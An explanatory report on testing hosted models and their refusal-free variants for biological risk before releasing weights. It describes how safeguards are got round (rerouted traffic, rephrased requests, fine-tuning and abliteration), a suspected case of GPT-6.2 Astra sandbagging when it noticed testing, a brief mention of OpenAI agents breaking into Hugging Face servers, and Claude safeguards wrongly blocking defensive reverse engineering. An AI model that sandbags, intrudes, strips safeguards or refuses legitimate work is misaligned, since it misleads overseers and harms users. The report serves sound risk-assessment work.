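# Evaluating Safeguarded Hosted Models Before Releasing Weights Without Safeguards

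## How safeguards on a hosted model differ from those in released weights

A large language model is a computer program whose answers depend on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. In a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send text and get text back through an app or a programming interface. The developer can instead publish the weights, which lets anyone download, run and modify them. Anthropic's Claude models are hosted, while Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 have released weights.

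Developers of hosted models and of released weights both try to prevent dangerous uses, and help with biological weapons matters most here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. It also estimates that the best released weights trail the best hosted models by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. If that lag holds, models about as capable as those are becoming available to download without most of the extra safeguards.

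A developer that tests its hosted model and finds little danger has tested the model and its safeguards together. The result may reveal little about the danger of the weights alone, because once they are public, people can remove the refusals and no other safeguards remain. If so, evaluators need to decide which version of the model to test before release and how hard to try to get dangerous answers out of it.

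### A hazardous request to a hosted model

A hosted model can have two kinds of safeguards. A model-level safeguard is part of the weights; the main example is a trained tendency to refuse hazardous requests. A system-level safeguard runs outside the model, on the provider's servers. One example is a classifier, a separate program that sorts text into hazardous and harmless. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI lists both kinds among its defences against cyber misuse, starting with trained refusals, followed by system-level classifiers, and then offline detection and threat disruption.

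One real case involved most of these layers. In *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, Singh (2026) describes a request for Claude to prepare a grant application for research that would have made chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Such work has legitimate uses in vaccine development, but this application had links to a military research institute and described its researchers as civilians.

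The first layer checks who is sending a request and from where. It failed here because an intermediary platform routed the traffic through US infrastructure, bypassing Anthropic's regional restrictions. The next layer, Anthropic's biological safety classifier, blocked the request in May 2026. If it hadn't, the model might still have refused, and if the model had answered, an output classifier could have blocked the answer.

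Input and output classifiers block text that the model's own refusals let through. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) includes a test on chemistry questions like those that ordinary users ask. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. Since the questions were mostly harmless, these figures measure how much the extra layer inconveniences users and are weak evidence of how much harm it prevents.

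Anthropic followed the block with slower safeguards. It investigated, banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator still came back with new identities, and the intermediary platform had a fallback that sent prompts Claude rejected to other models with more permissive safeguards.

Hosted safeguards also fail in simpler ways. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese municipal police operation in which Claude refused to produce a surveillance report, then complied when the user rephrased the request. Still, a request to a hosted model has to get past several layers of safeguards, and a provider who notices a failure can respond to it.

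### The same request to downloaded weights

Suppose the applicant had instead downloaded an equally capable model onto a computer in their office. There would be no account, and therefore no regional check, and no input classifier unless the applicant installed one. Developers can publish a guard model, which is a classifier meant to run alongside the main model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts guard models among the add-on safeguards. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think such tools are well worth releasing with the weights, but point out that users can trivially disable them.

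The model's trained refusal is in the weights, so it survives the download, but it is the only protection left. No output classifier checks the answers, no one monitors the conversation because the text never leaves the user's computer, and no provider has an account to ban.

Anthropic encountered this limit in a case unrelated to biology. A consultant had used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which ended the consultant's use of Claude for design and engineering. The ban did not affect the finished platform, which ran on local models on the customer's own premises.

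Some model-level safeguards also depend on the system around them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra, its hosted flagship, to apply stricter limits to users flagged as potentially high risk. If the weights of such a model were public, no one would be flagging users. The system card also reports tests of Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, with the production safeguards switched off. OpenAI notes that these tests measure only one layer. That layer would remain after a release, but the tests cover only attackers who write prompts, and someone who holds the weights can also change them.

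### Why refusals come off easily

The usual way to change released weights is fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small amount of new data. Developers use it to train a model to refuse some requests, and other people can use it to remove those refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites early work in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred training examples. Those models are old, but removing refusals has not obviously become harder. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that it can be done in minutes with a few dozen examples.

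Abliteration removes a model's refusals without further training. The name combines "ablation" and "obliteration" (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*), and the technique grew out of a finding about how models represent refusal internally. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and each list can be treated as a point in a space with very many dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) identified one direction in that space on which refusal depended, and abliteration changes the weights to suppress it. The chat models in the study refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions, but suppressing the direction reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions.

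*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds that each has a distinct direction, though they share a common core. It also finds that some components of refusal remain after ablation. An assessor who removes one direction may therefore still be testing a model that declines some of the questions.

Both methods work with few resources because refusal training changes how often a model answers instead of refusing but leaves its capability mostly intact. Capability here means how good the answers are when the model gives them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a passage from Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. A little more fine-tuning can then restore a capability that seemed to be gone.

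Work on model internals also supports this. *Minionese* (2026) summarises results from Zhao and colleagues, who found separate mechanisms for detecting that a request is harmful and for refusing it. A jailbroken model can still detect the harm while it answers.

So a test that counts dangerous answers mixes two quantities. A model that refuses every question and a model that knows nothing about the subject both score zero, and only the second is still harmless after an afternoon of fine-tuning. (Developers can try to produce the second sort by filtering hazardous material out of the training data, which is a different kind of safeguard from a refusal.)

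*The Open-Weight Paradox* raises a fair objection to distinguishing models by whether their weights are released, which is that refusals can be removed from hosted models too. Many providers sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have used OpenAI's to strip refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo. A provider that offers fine-tuning ought to test its model as if the refusals could disappear. But the provider of a hosted model can also inspect the training data customers submit, keep running its classifiers on the model's outputs, and close accounts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* grants that hosted models share the problem, and adds that removal is far cheaper, and irreversible, once the weights are public.

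### Four versions of the model to test

An assessor can therefore choose between four versions of what is nominally one model. They run from the most protected to the least.

1. The hosted product is the model with its classifiers, account checks and monitoring in place. It represents what a customer of the provider meets. After release, nobody who downloads the weights has to go through it.
2. The weights as released have their trained refusals and nothing around them. They represent a user who downloads the model and changes nothing, which anyone can do who owns or rents suitable hardware.
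3. The refusal-free variant is the same model after fine-tuning or abliteration has removed the refusals. Developers often make one internally and call it "helpful-only"; other sources say railfree, anti-refusal or abliterated. It represents a user who wants hazardous answers and takes the cheapest route to them.
4. The worst-case fine-tuned variant has lost its refusals and then had further training to make it as capable as possible in a dangerous domain. It represents a determined group with expertise, suitable data and some money.

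The third version takes less skill to obtain than it might seem, because other people have already made and uploaded it. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing models. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told the outlet that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. He sells protection against such threats and may be overstating the case, but the claim seems safe to assume for a popular model.

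It is harder to say who could make the fourth version. Casper and colleagues note that even if a model resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, running them may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows how much of an obstacle the training data is. A group that succeeded could also upload its work, and using it would then take only as much skill as the third version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a worst-case assessment of open weights has to analyse the harm they could do under malicious fine-tuning.

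After choosing which version of a model to test, an assessor still has to decide how hard to test it. Elicitation is the effort to bring out what a model can do through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or training, and an assessor can put a lot of work or very little into any of these. Casper and colleagues point to evidence that fine-tuning a model on a few examples, or letting it reason for longer, can raise its capabilities well above those its developer advertised, so a low score after little elicitation is weak evidence of low capability.

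Evaluators can also easily test a model's willingness to answer when they mean to test its capability. Mindgard spent a week on Kimi 2.6, a model with released weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and got it to produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons by prompting alone. This showed that the model could be made willing to give such instructions, but not whether they would have worked.

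### Release cannot be undone

If a provider misjudges a hosted model, the mistake can be expensive and embarrassing, but the provider can correct it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 and which had more than 3 million monthly downloads when they wrote. OpenAI could have withdrawn its own copy, but not the copies on other people's computers.

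Bengio and colleagues note that platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but a motivated user will still find a stored or rehosted copy. Hosted providers can also roll out a fix to every customer at once. A developer who has released weights can publish a better version but cannot make anyone switch to it, especially people who prefer the old version because of its flaws.

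Releasing the weights also ends monitoring, so the developer loses its chance to discover that the assessment was wrong. Anthropic learned about the chikungunya application because the request passed through its servers. Had the applicant used downloaded weights, Anthropic or any other developer would probably never have heard of it. People who want to get more out of the weights also have years to try, using whatever methods they invent after the assessment ends. An underestimate can therefore lead to harm over a much longer period, which is why the choice between the four versions matters more for weights than for a hosted product.

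Outsiders can study released weights and find flaws that the developer missed, though Bengio and colleagues say there is no guarantee that they will. Hosted safeguards can also hinder defenders. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the company used open-weight models in its investigation because the safeguards on Claude models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. Bengio and colleagues say that before publishing weights, developers should run the established tests for hosted models and then additional ones, since bad actors can fine-tune the model and remove its protections. They do not argue against publishing weights as such.

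### Why biological tests use stand-ins

Biology poses a further difficulty whichever version of a model is tested, because assessors cannot ethically or legally have people try to make a biological weapon to see whether the model helps. They instead use proxy benchmarks, which are harmless or partial tasks that stand in for the dangerous one, such as exam questions about virology or problems in diagnosing a failed laboratory procedure. Cybersecurity is easier to test directly because assessors can have a model attack a practice network and see whether it gets in.

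A proxy test, such as a set of written questions, can overstate or understate how much a model would help a novice in a laboratory. The model may answer the questions well but be little use in practice, or it may supply a piece of practical advice that the novice needs and no question covered. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

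Monitoring real users of a hosted model does not fully reveal the risk of releasing its weights without safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five biological cases, including the chikungunya application. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* quotes the company as saying that the cases "provide evidence of capability". Anthropic added that the cases could not show that anyone would ever use this capability to build a weapon. The users were working scientists, and the company could not say that they intended harm.

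Two gaps therefore separate a hosted model's biological score from the danger of its released weights. The test uses a proxy for the real task, and it measures the safeguarded model rather than whatever people will make from the downloaded weights. Assessors can do little about the first gap, but the second depends on which version they test and how much effort they put into it.

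## What tests of a safeguarded model show about its weights

When a safeguarded model scores badly on hazardous questions, it may lack the knowledge or may be withholding it, and only a lack of knowledge is reassuring about its weights. Questioning the model at length doesn't always settle the matter. In April 2026 SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks from AI, had early access to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the provider's content filter switched off. Three of its scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours questioning the models. SecureBio reports that refusals made it hard to find the limits of the models' knowledge in two of the scientists' own specialities. On topics outside virology, which triggered fewer refusals, the later version gave consistently accurate answers. The conversations couldn't show whether it knew as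 much about virology, though that would be a reasonable guess.

### What refusals do to a score

Suppose a model refuses 90 of the 100 questions on a biology test and gets 6 of the other 10 right. Its raw score, which counts refusals as wrong answers, is 6%. Its refusal-corrected score, which covers only the questions it answered, is 60%. An assessor of released weights wants the refusal-free score, which is the score the model would get if it answered every question. This test shows only that the refusal-free score is between 6%, if the model would get all 90 refused questions wrong, and 96%, if it would get them all right.

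In general, let *s* be the raw score and *r* the share of questions refused. The refusal-corrected score is *s* / (1 − *r*), and the refusal-free score lies somewhere between *s* and *s* + *r*. The range is exactly as wide as the refusal rate. With 2% refusals an assessor can nearly ignore the problem, and with 90% the test has hardly measured capability at all. A score of zero where the model refused, which is what OpenAI recorded for gpt-oss, is only the bottom of the range. (The bounds assume that removing the refusals leaves the model's other answers unchanged, which is only roughly true.)

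The refusal-corrected score of 60% is right only if the model would do as well on the 90 questions it refused as it did on the 10 it answered. Even if those 10 were a random sample, 6 right answers would fit a true accuracy anywhere from about 26% to 88%. But the sample isn't random, because refusals depend on what a question is about, and the questions that look most dangerous are left out.

This bias can go either way. The refusal-corrected score is too low if the name of a dangerous pathogen triggers refusals of questions a student could answer. It is too high if the refused questions are the hardest ones, as detailed practical questions may be.

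A recent OpenAI release gives a rough idea, from one case, of how refusals can lower a safeguarded model's test score. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations that has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no additional training, but refuses less. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. Because the weights were the same, the 15-point gap came from the difference in refusals.

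Astra's refusal-corrected score on that test is about 89%. If Rosalind answered everything that Astra did plus another 20% of the questions, it got only about three-quarters of the additional ones right. So the refused questions were harder, and Astra's refusal-corrected score was somewhat too high. This arithmetic is rough because the scores use the most common answer from 32 attempts, while the refusal rates may count each attempt separately.

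OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, which gives the top of the range, to allow for capability that safety training may be hiding. For Rosalind this score was 85.0%, while the raw score was 78.3%. Only the higher score passes the 80% that OpenAI treats as indicating High capability, the level just below Critical in its safety framework. Using the top of the range is a sensible precaution for anyone who can't test a refusal-free variant, but it becomes useless as refusals increase. A model with no biology knowledge that refused 90% of the questions would score at least 90%.

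The same bias can affect comparisons between models. On SecureBio's test of practical knowledge about especially worrying human pathogens, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost no questions. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 had a higher refusal-corrected score but refused more than 90% of the questions. It could hardly have earned more than 10% of the available marks, so what it would have scored without refusing could be almost anything. SecureBio flags such results on its charts, which is better than ranking them alongside results with few refusals.

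### Refusals that still help, and wrong answers that may be deliberate

The bounds treat each response as either a refusal or an answer, but real responses can combine the two. In one group of agentic tasks, where a model works through several steps with software tools, GPT-5.5 fully or partly refused 23% of attempts at one task but typically still submitted a partly correct answer. On another task, it stated a refusal in every run but still earned some marks because it suggested a "safer" alternative that met many of the original criteria.

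SecureBio's refusal-corrected score on that second group of tasks excludes every run containing a refusal statement, even runs that earned marks. The correction can therefore discard direct evidence of what the model can do. Since a run can contain a refusal and still earn marks, a 100% refusal rate doesn't mean the model gave no help. For released weights, assessors should count refusals and also grade what follows them, because a user can get that material without modifying anything.

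A model might also answer badly on purpose without refusing, which researchers call sandbagging. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi's best guess is that GPT-6.2 Astra noticed it was being tested and made less effort. OpenAI's biology tests found very little progress over the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found both gains and losses. OpenAI also reported more signs that the new model could tell when it was being evaluated.

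The evidence for this suspicion is thin. The evaluators used different tests, and a model that improved in some areas and got worse in others would produce much the same pattern. If the suspicion is correct, though, the top of the range is no longer an upper limit, because some wrong answers, like refusals, reflect what the model will not do rather than what it cannot do. Removing refusals wouldn't necessarily fix that, since a variant without refusals could underperform too.

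### One model under several sets of safeguards

The most direct way to separate a model's willingness from its capability is to hold the model fixed and change its safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such an assessment. SecureBio received access in late October 2026, about three weeks before the public release, and tested several variants built on the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model's training). One variant kept its trained refusals but had OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off. A refusal-free variant, which OpenAI did not release, had neither kind of biological safeguard. The rest had the full production safeguards.

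On one hazardous agentic benchmark, the refusal rates were as follows.

| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Trained refusals | Classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early variant | Yes | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated variant | Yes | Off | 100% |
| Production configurations | Yes | On | 100% |
| Refusal-free variant | No | Off | 0% |

The early variant was surprising because previous OpenAI models, with their classifiers off, had refused every request on this benchmark. In some cases it replaced the hazardous material in the request with something harmless and kept helping, and SecureBio points out that a user could apply that help to the original material. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied the updated variant about a week later.

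The production configurations refused every request throughout. An evaluator with access only to those configurations would have recorded a 100% refusal rate and had no reason to suspect that the model's trained refusals had nearly disappeared. Trained refusals are one layer of protection in a hosted product, which matters if someone gets past the classifiers, but they would have been the only layer in released weights.

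OpenAI has not published the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra. If it did, the production row of the table would no longer apply to anyone who downloaded them. The updated variant's refusals might remain in the downloaded weights if OpenAI had trained them in and not just added instructions on its own servers, but only until someone removed them. The refusal-free row would then be the relevant one. The refusal-free variant scored 69.8% on this benchmark, where the same checkpoint gives customers no help when its safeguards are in place. A group that also trained the weights for the task might score higher.

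The variants scored much more alike on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory work and troubleshooting. The early variant scored about 61%, and the four variants SecureBio plotted scored between about 59% and 62%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. These scores are corrected for refusals, so they measure the quality of the answers, not how much help a customer would get.

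The spread is small partly because of how SecureBio built the test. It covers virology methods with possible harmful uses but leaves out overtly hazardous material, and GPT-5.5 refused none of the questions. A score from any variant should therefore apply quite well to the weights. It is less informative about overtly hazardous questions, where the safeguards have the most effect and where an assessor of released weights most needs an answer.

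Refusal rates also go out of date. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of questions it should refuse rose by almost 30% within three months. The increase came from new refusals in Google's API, not from the model itself, so published weights would not have included any of it.

### When the hosted product scores higher than its weights

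A hosted model can also score higher than its weights would alone, because the product may include software outside the weights, such as web search, a terminal for running code, or scaffolding that lets the model plan and use tools over many steps. ChatGPT agent, for example, combined a remote browser, a terminal and connections to outside data such as Google Drive. OpenAI treated its launch as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, and that classification applied to the model and tools together.

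A tool can have only a small effect on a model's score. SecureBio first recorded 61.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a test of rare expert knowledge in biology, then found that web search had been on for Astra but off for the comparison models. Infobae reports a corrected score of 59.2%, and a difference of 2.4 points wouldn't change many release decisions. Tools probably matter more in agentic tasks, where a model without a terminal may be unable to complete the work.

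Still, scaffolding and search are widely available, and anyone who can download and run a large model can probably connect it to both. It is therefore more useful to compare the hosted product with the weights plus whatever tools a capable user could attach. The hosted product's score might overstate the danger of the weights on the day of release but be about right a few months later, once people have built the missing tools.

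The comparison should also account for computing power. OpenAI tested Rosalind's scientific abilities with the largest reasoning budget it tried, and choosing the most common of 32 answers takes about 32 times as much computation as generating one. A person with a single graphics card can't match that, though a group that rents servers can.

Refusals lower a hosted model's test score and tools can raise it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. An assessor can measure each effect separately by testing the same refusal-free variant of the model with and without tools. Customers of the hosted product don't have the access this requires.

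### A laboratory trial with novices

All of these scores come from written or computer-based tasks. The best public evidence on whether models help people with laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attempted tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus, using harmless materials and with no instruction from staff.

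The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). These results don't show a benefit, but the numbers are too small to rule one out. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the work was much harder than they expected. They calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

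Other results lean towards a modest effect. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through each procedure, even if they didn't finish.

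The trial's implications for released weights depend partly on which safeguards were active. Participants used the commercial models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. The methods section doesn't mention removing trained refusals, so the models could probably still refuse. The nearest equivalent is a set of released weights that nobody has modified. Because the materials were harmless, refusals may rarely have come up, but the trial can't show how much a refusal-free variant would help someone working on a dangerous pathogen.

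Classifiers, at least, did not cause the weak result, and removing refusals would not have fixed the problems that arose. The models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and 40% of the participants who had models never uploaded an image for analysis. People who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

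Newer models and better interfaces might help novices more than those in the trial did, and people have years to combine them with published weights. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk. The models in the trial are also more than a year old. If the best released weights trail the best hosted models by less than a year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates, comparable weights are probably already available to download. The trial is moderately reassuring about what novices could do with those weights. For a developer about to publish something closer to GPT-6.2 Astra, it is mainly a reason to doubt that a high score on a virology test translates directly into success in the laboratory.

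### What a monitored hosted phase can reveal

Some developers propose gathering evidence from real use before publishing weights. Thinking Machines, which released the weights of its Inkling models after testing them with their refusals removed, describes a staged release in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The release begins with access for a limited group, widens to monitored public access and may end with open weights. At each stage, the developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

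During a monitored phase, a developer can see which hazardous requests people make and how often, which jailbreaks work, and how people combine the model with other tools. The developer may also find kinds of misuse that no evaluator thought to test, as Anthropic did with the grant application on chikungunya virus. If monitoring finds serious attempts at misuse that the model would have been able to help with, that is strong evidence against publishing the weights.

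A monitored phase that finds no misuse is much weaker evidence for publishing the weights. Suppose a developer monitored 100,000 users and found no serious attempt at biological misuse. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, or 30 people among a million who downloaded the weights. Even this assumes that monitoring catches every attempt and that the same sorts of people use both versions, and neither assumption is safe.

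Monitoring misses some misuse, or at least the public doesn't hear about what it catches. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that University of Cambridge researchers found Boko Haram militants using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, including to design explosive devices. Developers' policies prohibit such use, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind monitor account activity. The companies may have noticed the militants' use without disclosing it, but the Cambridge study revealed its extent.

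Users also behave differently when they know a provider is watching. A careful person with a dangerous project has good reason to avoid a monitored service and wait for the weights, so a monitored sample misses the people the developer most needs to know about. Vetting makes this sampling problem worse. The approved laboratories that use GPT-Rosalind-6 can show how scientists work with a more permissive model, but OpenAI selected them because they had legitimate purposes.

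Working safeguards also limit the evidence, because when a classifier blocks a request, the developer learns that someone wanted hazardous help but not how good the help would have been. To find out, the developer has to run the request internally on a refusal-free variant and have experts grade the answer. Blocked requests could be very useful for choosing what to test, since they come from actual users rather than evaluators.

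An ordinary hosted phase also doesn't show how people would modify the weights, because customers can't change them. Thinking Machines suggests hosted fine-tuning as an intermediate stage, in which customers could modify the weights under the provider's supervision. The company sells such a service, so it has an interest in the idea, but this stage is closer to the conditions after release. A provider could see which modifications people attempt and test the resulting models for hazardous capability. It would still miss modifications that people are unwilling to attempt on somebody else's servers.

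The plan also calls for giving defenders and vetted safety researchers access, which can both measure and reduce the harm of an eventual release. Early access reduces harm most in cybersecurity, where defenders can patch software before the release. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could prepare their defences before the public got it. Biology has no close equivalent of a software patch, and vaccines and better outbreak surveillance usually take far longer to develop than a staged release would last. A few months of monitored access may therefore noticeably improve the world's preparation for a model's hacking skills but do little to prepare it for the model's virology skills.

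Thinking Machines leaves open what evidence should justify moving to the next stage and what should halt the process. Without these criteria, a developer that wants to release the weights can treat almost any uneventful period as support for doing so. A monitored phase can reveal a reason to stop and help the developer improve its tests of the refusal-free variant. It can't replace those tests, because all its observations come from a model that still has its safeguards, and they end when the weights are released.

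## Experiments that measure a model before and after its refusals are removed

SecureBio could compare GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its refusals only because OpenAI supplied a refusal-free variant. When a model's weights are released, anyone can remove its refusals and run the same comparison. Esvelt (2023) ran an early version of this experiment at a hackathon, using Llama 2 70B with and without its safeguards. Having people question both versions of a model shows how much more they get from one than the other, but it doesn't separately measure what the model knows and how often it answers.

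In July 2025 the research organisation FAR.AI published *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed models' refusals in more than one way and measured each model before and after. They tested eleven models from two families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, or weights (usually written 0.5B and 405B).

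### Multiplying accuracy by compliance

The quantity they wanted was the safety gap, meaning the difference in usable dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. The obvious way to measure it would be to give both versions realistic dangerous requests and have experts check the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. So they measured accuracy on a proxy benchmark of mostly harmless questions, measured the compliance rate on a separate set of hazardous requests, and multiplied the two:

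effective dangerous capability = proxy accuracy × compliance rate

A model that gets 70% of the proxy questions right and complies with 5% of hazardous requests has an effective dangerous capability of 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. Suppose removing its refusals slightly damages its capabilities, so that accuracy falls to 68%, but raises compliance to 95%. The estimate becomes 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.646, about eighteen times as high. The safety gap, which is the difference between the two estimates, is 0.611.

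A weaker model with the same refusal rates might start at 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025 and end at 0.48 × 0.95 = 0.456, a gap of 0.431. The two models differ by 0.19 after removal but only 0.01 before it, so a test of the safeguarded versions would hardly distinguish them.

If removal leaves accuracy *a* unchanged and raises compliance from *c*₀ to *c*₁, the gap is *a* × (*c*₁ − *c*₀). For models with the same refusal rates before and after removal, the gap is therefore proportional to accuracy. Larger models are usually more accurate, so their gaps are usually wider.

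Refusal rates often differ between models, though, and SecureBio found huge variation in how current models handle hazardous biology requests. A small gap between the scores before and after removal can mean that a model knows little, or that it already answered most hazardous requests with its safeguards in place. A model that never refuses has a gap of zero, but that doesn't make it any safer. The score after removal matters more than the gap for deciding whether to publish weights, since the gap mainly measures how misleading a test of the safeguarded model would have been.

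### How the study measured each part

Dombrowski and colleagues measured accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Models rarely refuse these questions because most are harmless by themselves. To deal with any remaining refusals, they didn't wait for the model to write an answer.

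A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a model reads a question with options A to D and assigns 90% to the opening word of a refusal, 6% to B, 2% to C, and 1% each to A and D. An ordinary test would record a refusal. The researchers compared only the four letters and recorded the most probable one, which here would be B.

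Taking the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability gives a score for every question without removing any refusals. This would help greatly where refusals otherwise leave a wide range of possible scores. The tester needs the probabilities, which anyone with the weights can get but a customer of a hosted model often can't. The method works only where the answer is a single letter, so it can't score a written protocol or a task with several steps. It also assumes that the letter a refusing model ranks highest is the one it would have given if it had cooperated. Accuracy in the study barely changed after refusals were removed, which fits this assumption, but WMDP provokes so few refusals that this is a fairly easy test of the method.

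To measure compliance, the researchers had another language model write hazardous requests and used a classifier to discard the ones that looked safe. That left 1,111 requests, 283 of them about biological weapons. An automated grader called StrongREJECT then judged whether each response complied. Nobody checked whether the responses were correct, and the researchers published the requests without answers.

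They measured answer quality separately, with 100 harmless trivia questions and Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Quality isn't part of the estimator.

### What happened when the refusals came off

The researchers fine-tuned models on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant responses, and also used abliteration. The table shows the biology results for four of the Llama models. Each estimate is the product of the rounded accuracy and compliance figures.

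| Model | Version | Accuracy | Compliance rate | Estimate | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Original | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Fine-tuned | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Abliterated | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Abliterated | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
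| Llama 3.3 70B | Original | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Fine-tuned | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Abliterated | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Original | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Fine-tuned | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

Removal changed compliance enormously and accuracy hardly at all. In every model that the researchers managed to abliterate, biology accuracy moved by two percentage points at most. Meta's safety training had evidently made the models less willing to answer hazardous requests without making them know less. (Some defences meant to survive modification, such as the filtered training data that O'Brien and colleagues tested, try to lower accuracy instead.)

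The original versions of the 1B and 405B models have nearly the same estimate, 0.01 and 0.03. After fine-tuning, the estimates are 0.33 and 0.68. A developer that tested only safeguarded versions as it built larger models would have seen little sign of growing danger, because the larger model still refused almost everything even though it contained far more knowledge.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models get larger. Their figures support this over the whole range of sizes, but the gap doesn't widen with every increase in size. After abliteration, it is 0.73 for the 8B model and 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B, because the original 70B model already complied with 18% of the requests. The older Llama 3.1 70B complied with 39% and has a gap of about 0.50. Both 70B models are still more capable than the 8B model once their refusals are removed. The more reliable finding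 seems to be that the score after removal rises with size throughout the Llama family, with both abliteration and fine-tuning on harmful requests.

The abliterated score nearly doubles between the 1B and 8B models, but greater knowledge explains only part of the increase. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 1.3 and compliance by a factor of about 1.5, so most of the increase came from abliteration working better on the larger model.

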